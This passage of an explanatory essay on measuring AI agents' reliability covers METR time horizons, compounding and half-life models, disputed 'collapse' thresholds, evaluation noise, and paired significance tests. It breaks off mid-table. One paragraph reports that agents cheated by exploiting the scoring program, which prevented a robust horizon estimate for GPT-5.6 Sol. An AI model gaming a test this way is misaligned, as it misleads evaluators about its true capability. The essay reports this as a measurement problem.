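METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made by joining simpler pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

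Their fuller model also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the AI systems are the test-takers and the tasks are the questions. Each task's difficulty can be above or below the level the spline predicts from its human time, and a whole family of tasks can be harder or easier than predicted.

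The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were, on average, barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

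Where success rate changes little with task length, even good data cannot give a precise limit. Suppose an agent succeeds on 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. An error of two percentage points could put its 50% horizon anywhere between those lengths. A rule based on task length would be almost useless within that range, and the user would do better to look for another operating condition.

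To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models scored better on average than a shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The curves for the strongest systems nearly coincided, so the re-estimate gives little reason to change recent figures.

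They also found that METR's published horizons match their own ability scores almost exactly once those scores are put on the same scale. The chart may therefore rank general ability well even where it gives the wrong task length. A good ranking is enough for tracking progress, but a user who needs an operating limit must have the correct length.

The straight line may also not hold for tasks that take humans more than 30 hours, the upper end of METR's range, or for other kinds of work. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a low correlation between the time tasks take humans and AI success.

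### When the system outgrows the test

A test can locate a limit only if it includes enough tasks on both sides of it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best systems passed so much of it that it could barely separate them. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

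Suppose all 31 of the long tasks take 16 hours and β is 0.6. An agent with a 30-hour horizon would pass about 18 of them, and an agent with a 60-hour horizon about 21. That difference of three passes is about the size of the variation expected from chance, so better curve fitting could not reliably tell the two agents apart from these results.

The lack of long tasks can also make the estimated task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time very sensitive to assumptions. One estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without written reasoning, fell from about 150 minutes to 19 when analysts added hypothetical longer tasks. When there are few real failures on long tasks, the shape of the fitted curve largely determines where it crosses 50%, and assumed results for hypothetical tasks can outweigh real ones.

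Cheating can also make the horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR reported that cheating had prevented it from giving a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. When an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a pass may overestimate the horizon, and counting it as a failure may underestimate it. Dropping the run leaves less data, probably where data are already scarcest, if agents cheat more on tasks they find hard.

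### The November 2026 suite

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite that METR released on 20 November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a measured limit goes out of date quickly.

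To time the longer tasks properly, people have to spend a week on each one. Otherwise, an expert has to estimate the time, and in METR's earlier data expert estimates were noisier than measured times.

Results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, though a design can apparently reach that bar without being useful to METR.

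These results cannot be placed on the time-horizon curve, because a design that takes a researcher two days can fail for reasons unrelated to how long the work takes. They show how much a limit depends on the measure of success. METR had already found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. A project's maintainers might reject code that passes every test.

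Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models less successful on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

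Naam's comparison uses horizons converted from scores on a different index, which combines many benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a company deciding how long a task to give an AI system.

### Using a 50% figure when the job needs 95%

A 50% horizon is useful for comparing agents on similar work and for following progress. It also gives a rough upper bound on task length for a user who needs 95% success. An agent that fails half the time on 12-hour software tasks is too unreliable for that user at that length. How much shorter the tasks need to be depends on β, and the lengths in the earlier table range from 38 minutes down to under 4 minutes.

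This gap persists as the horizon grows. If β stays the same, the 95% limit doubles whenever the 50% horizon does, but it reaches any given length later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 95% limit would reach 12 hours about 15 months after the 50% horizon does if β = 1, or about 27 months after if β = 0.56. Both figures assume that the trend continues and that the curve remains accurate far from its midpoint.

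Retrying does not reliably raise a 50% success rate to 95%, because an agent may pass some tasks every time and never pass others.

The company with the contract system could use METR's method with pages in place of hours. Suppose its system is right on 95% of 60-page contracts and 80% of 150-page contracts. A logistic curve through those two points has a β of 1.7 and falls to 50% at about 340 pages. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a 340-page horizon, even though the finance department should not trust the system on contracts longer than 60 pages.

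The same curve overestimates accuracy on short contracts. It predicts 99.8% at 10 pages, but the system actually achieves 97% on short contracts because it makes a few ordinary errors at any length. A version of the formula with a ceiling on accuracy, like the one METR tried, would fit better.

The company can avoid most of these assumptions by testing contracts of the length it is interested in. To show with 90% confidence that the system is at least 95% accurate on contracts of about 60 pages, it would need to find no errors in a random sample of 45, or at most one in a sample of 77. It has to choose the sample size beforehand, because extending the test after finding an error would reduce the confidence. A system that is right 97% of the time would pass the 45-contract test only about one time in four, so the company may need a larger sample to avoid rejecting a system that is good enough.

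## Whether performance drops suddenly or gradually

Suppose the contract system's accuracy falls from 95% at 60 pages to 94% at 70. A clerk who mistakenly accepts a 65-page contract adds little risk, and the company has time to notice extra errors as its contracts get longer. If accuracy instead drops to 50% at 62 pages, half the answers about that 65-page contract would be wrong. The company would need a safety margin, such as a limit of 50 pages, and could not estimate accuracy at 60 pages by averaging its results at 40 and 80.

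### Compounding and the half-life model

Some of the decline on long tasks comes from multiplying the success rates of individual steps. If a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability *r*, the whole task succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ. With *r* at 99%, an agent completes five steps about 95% of the time, 69 steps about half the time and 300 steps about 5% of the time. With *r* at 99.9%, it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rates.

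Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's early data. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

*s(t)* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the human time and *h*, the half-life, is the 50% time horizon. The longest task the agent completes with probability *p* takes *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% limit is therefore about a third of the 50% limit, the 90% limit about a seventh and the 99% limit about a seventieth.

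The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it gets through both only 25% of the time. Ord suggested that this pattern, if it holds, means agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate predicts about 6%. But that could also be because the data combined stronger and weaker people.

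The half-life model fits METR's measurements only roughly, and it tends to overestimate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at high success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% limits four to six times shorter than 50% limits, while the half-life model predicts about three times. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% limit of 12 hours, so the half-life model predicts an 80% limit of nearly four hours, but METR measured a little over one.

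Compounding still helps check claims of sudden collapse. If the failure rate per step is constant, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. Doubling the steps therefore can't cut success by more than 25 percentage points. A larger drop needs another explanation, such as later steps being harder.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

METR's curves fall more slowly on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded from this that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because they would have the same shape if every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

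For example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. In the sixth hour, about 7% of the remaining attempts fail, because most of them are on easy tasks. The overall failure rate falls even though the hourly chance of failure on each task stays the same.

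Zhao also tested an assumption behind any compounding calculation, that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a starting number and lists of coefficients, and had to do 24 or 48 steps of multiplication and addition. The short problems were the first 24 steps of the long ones. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long runs. The gap reappeared in three more experiments with new problems, including one on a different model. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the gap.

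The failure rate also rose during the long runs. If it had stayed at its level over the first 24 steps, the model's success rate on all 48 steps would have been about 50 percentage points higher. Anyone who extrapolated from a 24-step test on this task would have set the limit far too high.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) directly compared three possible shapes of decline, using nine mostly older models and four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Steady compounding fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations, and a threshold fitted best in the other eight. This is limited support for compounding, because the best of three shapes can still fit badly and each curve had at most five points.

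Success rates fell most steeply in a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to uncover one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% of the time at 16. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, doubling the length from eight to 16 would square the success rate, giving 76%, so a constant failure rate does not explain the last drop. The success rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts at each length, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between 76% and 13%.

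Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence that the failure rate rises. But an early mistake can make every later step wrong, so the figure partly counts the same mistake many times. A better measure would be the chance of a first mistake at each step, among runs with no earlier mistakes. Zhao's comparison of steps 24 and 48 is closer to this measure and also shows a rising rate.

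### An abrupt drop in a puzzle

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, propose that agents can fail because they have too much to keep track of, as well as through accumulated mistakes. They suggest that an agent's picture of the situation breaks down just past the limit of what it can track. They borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where water heats steadily and then boils, but claim only a similar pattern within the settings they tested.

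In their main experiment, Song and Cai had an agent move objects between rooms and containers. They varied the state size, which is the number of rooms, containers and items to track, and the state dependency, which is the number of conditions linking each subgoal to the current state of the puzzle. Combining sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6 gave 16 settings. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, attempted each setting 100 times, with at most 40 steps per attempt.

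The researchers looked for a "cliff", a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, and used a statistical test with a 1% false-positive rate to rule out smaller drops. Haiku succeeded every time on puzzles of size 5, less often at size 10, and never at 20 or 40. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved somewhat larger puzzles before it also failed. Both models also went from succeeding to failing in a navigation task and a tool-use task, though at different sizes and dependencies.

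After each action, the agent updated a written record of the puzzle, which Song and Cai compared with the true state in their simulator. They counted the record as failed once its average agreement with the true state, over a short run of steps, fell below half, and compared that moment with the agent's first invalid action. Across the three tasks and two models, they analysed failed runs near the drop in performance that contained both events. The record failed before the invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs and after it in at most 3%. In the rest, both happened in the same step. The median lead of the record's failure over the invalid action was two steps.

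Within each run, the decline was more gradual. For Haiku on the puzzle, average agreement between the record and the true state was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51% and finally 39%. An operator could use this decline as a warning only if they knew the true state, which nobody does outside a simulator. The analysis also covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often the record goes wrong in successful runs, where it would cause a false alarm.

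The evidence for a sudden drop is weaker, because each tested size is double the one before. Suppose success fell in a straight line from 100% at size 5 to zero at size 20, losing less than seven points with each added item. Tests at 5, 10 and 20 would give 100%, 67% and 0%, and the second drop would easily count as a cliff. The 40-step cap may also have contributed to the drop, if larger puzzles need more steps.

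Song and Cai ran a finer scan at the lowest dependency, which put Haiku's critical point at a size of about 14. This narrows down where success drops but does not establish how steeply, because the imaginary straight line also crosses 50%, at 12.5. The way they chose the puzzle for their main experiment also favours steep curves. It was the only candidate in a pilot that met all three of their criteria, one of which was that each model's success should fall by at least 20 points between some pair of neighbouring levels of dependency.

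In the same scan, the critical point was 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had a higher critical point than the larger GPT-4o, even though Song and Cai say stronger models reach the drop later. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the results give little idea of where a current leading model would fail.

The critical point would be a poor operating limit in any case, because success has already fallen by the time a puzzle reaches that size. With results from only the coarse grid, a user who needs 95% success can justify a limit of size 5. Tests at sizes 6, 7, 8 and 9 would probably raise that limit, and would show how much warning there is before success falls.

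### Longer texts and added examples

Performance can also drop suddenly as a text gets longer. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) gave 1,000 reading-comprehension questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its average F1 score was 0.556 on texts that filled 40% of its maximum input length and 0.302 at 50%, and the score did not recover on longer texts. The score fell over about 12,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 20 pages of a contract.

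Wang and colleagues put the threshold at 43.2% of maximum length and treat the close agreement of five detection methods as strong evidence. But the methods were likely to agree, because all five searched only between 30% and 60% of maximum length and four used the same filtering rules. The researchers also discarded every score of exactly 0 or 1 before the search. Because they gave a 1 whenever the correct answer appeared word for word in the model's reply, this removed fully correct answers as well as complete failures.

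The comparison also depends on which texts were long, because the shortest came from one dataset and the rest from another, and the questions differed from text to text. Asking the same question about the same passage, with varying amounts of text around it, would isolate the effect of length better. Wang and colleagues avoided this design because adding or cutting text can also affect performance. Their result is a good reason to test a model well below its advertised maximum length, but it does not show that other models fail at 43% of theirs.

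The sharpest drop in these studies came from adding correctly labelled example images to the prompt, which people do to improve accuracy. Rostami (2026) tested this in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* on models that sort images into four categories. Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time with no examples, 43% with one and 38% with 64. With one example, 83% of its answers repeated that example's label.

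Eight of the eleven open models lost some accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model, fell from 88% to 12% with four examples and then partly recovered. Rostami tested it only once, on 24 to 40 images, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

A user cannot leave a margin between zero examples and one, so the only protection is to test the system again whenever the prompt gains its first example. Some other declines were more gradual and easier to detect. SmolVLM-500M lost accuracy as examples were added, and a growing share of its answers were not valid labels. A simple format check would have caught that problem but missed Qwen2-VL-2B's decline, because that model always gave a valid label.

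### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that AI models' performance drops suddenly comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025. They gave increasingly large puzzles to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) describe the result as an abrupt fall in accuracy beyond a certain complexity. At that point, the models often wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more.

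Critics replied that some of the failures came from the test itself. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens per move, listing those moves would take more than 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. However, ten disks need only 1,023 moves, so the output limit does not explain failures at that size.

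In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of characters must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. Critics also pointed out that some of these puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. A model would fail such a puzzle even if it correctly said that the task was impossible.

Later models solved harder puzzles. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles with up to six levels of difficulty. On river crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, was among the models that often failed from level 2 upwards, while GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were reliable at every level. GPT-5 Pro also solved every level of a logic puzzle on which most of the models failed from level 3. But no model solved level 5 of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. The strongest of these models date from late 2025,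 so newer ones may well do better.

Averaged over all models and puzzles, performance fell most steeply between difficulty levels 3 and 4. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the point of steepest decline, which even a gradual decline has. They acknowledge that finer difficulty levels might reveal a more gradual fall.

They also expected genuine step-by-step reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But under their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the success rate can fall steeply without any change in how the model works. If each move is right with probability *p*, the model solves an *n*-disk puzzle with probability *p*^(2ⁿ − 1). The table shows the results for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right at every puzzle length.

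| Disks | Moves | Chance of a complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model's performance seems to collapse between 8 and 12 disks when plotted against the number of disks, but the same results form an ordinary half-life curve when plotted against the number of moves. We therefore can't tell from a steep fall whether a model follows a procedure or matches patterns.

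### Thresholds created by the scoring

The drop in the Tower of Hanoi results looks steep partly because one wrong move makes the whole answer count as a failure. All-or-nothing scoring can make a drop look steep even when tasks have the same number of parts. Suppose the contract system fills in 20 fields for every contract, and the company counts a contract as correct only if all 20 are right. If errors in different fields are independent, the score for whole contracts is the accuracy per field raised to the twentieth power.

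| Contract length | Accuracy per field | Contracts with all 20 fields right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages | 99.5% | 90% |
| 40 pages | 99% | 82% |
| 60 pages | 98% | 67% |
| 80 pages | 96% | 44% |
| 100 pages | 93% | 23% |
| 120 pages | 89% | 10% |

Accuracy per field falls by about ten points, while the score for whole contracts falls by 80. The whole-contract score falls less if the errors tend to occur in the same contracts. A company that needs every field right should still base its operating limit on the whole-contract column, but the steeper decline there doesn't show that something inside the model breaks at 60 or 80 pages.

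Accuracy per field remains useful for comparing systems on hard cases. Suppose one system gets 80% of fields right on very long contracts and another gets 60%. Their scores for whole contracts would be about 1% and almost zero, so in a test on 50 contracts, each system would probably have no successes, or one or two at most. The scores per field would show that the first system is much closer to being useful.

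Scoring a numerical measurement as pass or fail can also make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a blood-pressure monitor reads too high on average, with random variation around that average error (a standard deviation of 0.5 mmHg), and a reading passes if it is within 5 mmHg of the truth. As the average error grows from 0 to 3 mmHg, the pass rate stays close to 100%. As it grows from 4 to 6 mmHg, the pass rate falls from 98% to 2%. A hospital that recorded only passes and failures would get no warning before the drop, while one that recorded the average error would see the problem much earlier.

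## Telling a real loss of reliability from noise and routine variation

Suppose the company installs an update to its contract system. It runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 short contracts, and the number of correct answers falls from 970 to 958. The update may have made the system worse, or the score may have fallen by chance. To tell which, the company needs to know how much the score varies when nothing important has changed.

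### Where the variation comes from

A test score depends on which cases are in the test. It also depends on chance, because an AI system can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same input. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, show both kinds of variation. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

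Suppose the model has a 50% chance of passing each of the mixed tasks. Two-thirds of the variance in a single result comes from which task the evaluator picked, and one-third from chance differences between runs of the same task. If an evaluator can do 180 runs, running 30 tasks six times each would give a score that is typically off by about 7.8 percentage points. Running 180 different tasks once each would reduce that to 3.7 points. Repeated runs are still the only way to find out which tasks are unreliable, and six may be too few, because a model that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all six runs about half the time.

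A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. These differences partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open coding models in 12 configurations, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero did not remove the differences, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests still affect the output. In two runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and failed, and searched the whole directory in the other and succeeded.

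An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between runs with strict limits on memory and processing power and runs with no limits. Part of the gap came from crashes, which fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict limits to 0.5% without limits. The rest came from approaches that worked only with the extra memory, so the two setups were in effect different tests. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than three points unless the setups match. The benchmark's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for each task in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

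Grading errors can also distort scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. A consistent grading error like this therefore does more harm when a company compares a score with a required level than when it compares two versions of a system.

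When another AI model does the grading, the result also depends on which model the evaluator chose and how they worded its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring those two choices made the usual estimate of chance error 53% to 70% too small. Grading more cases does not help, because the same model with the same instructions repeats its mistakes.

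In live use, a score can fall because the mix of work has changed. If long contracts go from a tenth of the contract system's work to a fifth, its overall accuracy drops from 95.3% to 93.6%, even though it still gets 97% of short contracts and 80% of long ones right. The company can check for this by tracking accuracy separately for short and long contracts.

### Standard errors and sample sizes

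The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true success rate when chance is the only source of error. For a success rate *s* measured on *n* independent cases, it is

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

When a system scores 97% on 1,000 contracts, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 95.9% to 98.1%. At the same score on 200 contracts, the standard error is 1.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, as is standard in other sciences.

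The formula fails when a system makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. A tester can instead calculate the probability of an unbroken run directly. If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. A run of 59 therefore shows a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. A run of 58 is slightly too short, because its chance would be 5.1%. Allowing one error raises the number of cases needed to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124.

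A system that is right 97% of the time has a one-in-six chance of passing the 59-case test and a one-in-four chance of passing the 45-contract test, which uses 90% confidence.

Comparing two systems takes another calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

*n* = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

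That many runs would show which system is better on those 500 tasks, but not on programming tasks in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that repeating a test can never reveal the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since the questions stay the same. Devstral-2, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The standard error of a single run is 2.2 points when the choice of tasks is also counted, so the spread between runs alone would make the score look twice as precise as it is.

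### Cases that fail together

The formula for the standard error assumes that each case is independent. If the 1,000 contracts come from 100 suppliers, and each supplier uses its own template, the system will tend to get all of a supplier's contracts right or all of them wrong. For clusters of equal size *m* in which results have a correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

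With ten contracts per supplier and a correlation of 0.3 between contracts from the same supplier, the variance is 3.7 times what it would be if the contracts were independent. The standard error rises from 0.54 to 1.04 points, and the 1,000 contracts provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones. Similarly, 59 successes on contracts from one supplier are weak evidence of reliability on contracts from the other 99 suppliers.

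Corrections of this size occur on real benchmarks. Miller compared standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models. Accounting for clustering made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same school mathematics problems into several languages, and three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

### Comparing two versions case by case

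The company ran both versions of its system on the same contracts, so it can compare them contract by contract.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 954 | 16 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 26 |

The versions agree on 980 contracts, so only the other 20 can show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those 20 would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a fair coin toss. The chance of 16 or more going from right to wrong would then be 6,196 in 1,048,576, so *p* ≈ 0.006. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the update had made no difference.

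Comparing only the totals, 970 and 958, treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of contracts. The standard error of the difference is then 0.83 points, so the drop of 1.2 points is 1.4 standard errors (*p* ≈ 0.07). By the usual 5% standard, the company would have dismissed a loss that the paired comparison detects easily. Much of the apparent noise came from some contracts being harder than others, which affects both versions equally.

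Quinn McNemar published the original form of the paired test in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to test only for losses, which makes it more sensitive to them. The company has to decide to test only for losses before it sees the results.

They also derived the test's power, the probability that it detects a real loss. For *N* cases, a true drop in accuracy of δ and a share *f* of cases on which the versions disagree, the power at the 5% level is approximately

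1 − Φ( 1.645 − δ√(*N*/*f*) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 contracts, a true drop of 1.2 points and 2% disagreement, the power is about 85%. For a drop of 0.3 points it is only 17%, and the company would need about 13,700 contracts to raise it to 80%.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on language models compressed to run faster. They first made four changes that in theory alter nothing, such as repeating the run or using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers still switched between right and wrong, but in roughly equal numbers each way, and the test did not flag a loss. The smallest loss they highlight was 0.3 points, in a compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282 questions, where 453 answers got worse and 395 got better (*p* = 0.025). If the true drop was 0.3 points, the test had about a 67% chance of detecting it on that many questions,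 according to the power formula.

Testers can shorten a test by leaving out cases whose results never change. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed model ten times and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the answers that changed in two compressed versions. The shortened test is good only for comparisons, because its average no longer reflects the system's accuracy on ordinary work.

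Repeated runs of the same case do not count as separate cases. If the company ran its 1,000 contracts five times, got the same answers each time and counted every run separately, it would have 80 losses and 20 gains, and *p* would fall below one in a billion even though the extra runs added no information. Averaging the runs for each contract before testing for a difference avoids this. Clustering causes a similar problem. If all 16 losses came from one supplier's template, the company may have found one failure and counted it 16 times.

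Averaging runs and pairing cases work well together. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest difference detectable between two typical models is 11 points when only their averages are compared, 8 points when the problems are paired, and between 2 and 4 points when many answers to each problem are also averaged.

A test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance the largest change that would not matter, then tests whether the true change lies within that bound. It also compares a model with itself to confirm that the method finds no change when there is none. The contract company could accept only updates that lose less than one point. If 11 contracts got worse and 9 got better, the 95% upper bound on the loss would be 0.94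 points, and the update would just pass.

### Repeated looks and multiple comparisons

A 5% significance level allows one false alarm in twenty tests, so frequent testing produces frequent false alarms. If the company checks the accumulated results after every 200 contracts and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, its chance of a false alarm is about 14% over five checks and about 25% over twenty. If it tested a fresh sample each week, it would almost certainly have at least one false alarm within a year. The company can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or using a stricter threshold at each check, but monitoring that continues indefinitely needs methods designed for it.

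Testing many things at once has the same effect. If the contract system fills in 20 fields and the company tests each one separately at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed, assuming the fields are independent. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests gives a threshold of 0.0025 for each. A *p*-value of 0.006 for payment terms is therefore convincing if the company tested only that field, but not if it found the result by searching all 20.

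Rankings of several models have this problem too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models, a total of 15 pairs, on 1,497 questions. It concluded that claims about the models' order require pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Kübler and colleagues combined several benchmarks in three ways and raised an alarm if any of the three *p*-values fell below 0.05. This rule flagged a compressed model whose overall accuracy was only 0.11 points lower, with *p*-values of 0.21, 0.014 and 0.013. They tested 17 variants, so even a single test per variant would have produced nearly one false alarm on average if none had become worse. The loss may be real, but testing the model on new questions would give better evidence than combining the old results in another way.

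### Common causes, special causes and the required level

Common-cause variation is always present, while special-cause variation comes from something that has changed. The distinction goes back to Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who worked on the quality of telephone equipment in the 1920s. Searching for an explanation of every common-cause fluctuation wastes time, and adjusting the process in response can make it more variable.

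Shewhart's control chart separates the two kinds of variation by drawing limits three standard deviations from the average. The contract company sees an average of six errors a week in 200 short contracts, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the upper limit is about 13. A week with 11 errors is within the limit and needs no explanation. Chance alone would produce a week with 14 or more only about once in six years, so the company should look for a special cause. The chart does not identify that cause, which could be a software update, a new supplier or a new clerk who records the correct answers differently.

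The limits on the chart come from the system's past performance, not from the accuracy the finance department needs. A system that has been right 90% of the time for two years shows only common-cause variation, yet it has missed the required 95% throughout. Looking for a recent change won't help, so the company has to improve the system or give it easier work.

The reverse can also happen, as it did with the update. The loss is statistically significant, but the new version was still right on 95.8% of the 1,000 short contracts tested, which is above the required 95%. However, the company asked for 90% confidence that the true accuracy meets that level, and the tests give only 86%. If the true accuracy were exactly 95%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 42 errors or fewer about 14% of the time. The company doesn't have quite enough evidence to accept the new version, so it could go back to the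 old one or test more contracts.

### Two series of faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts of problems with its Claude models in 2025 and 2026 show how hard these distinctions are to make in practice. The company traced each series of complaints to three overlapping causes.

| What changed | Dates | Effect | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
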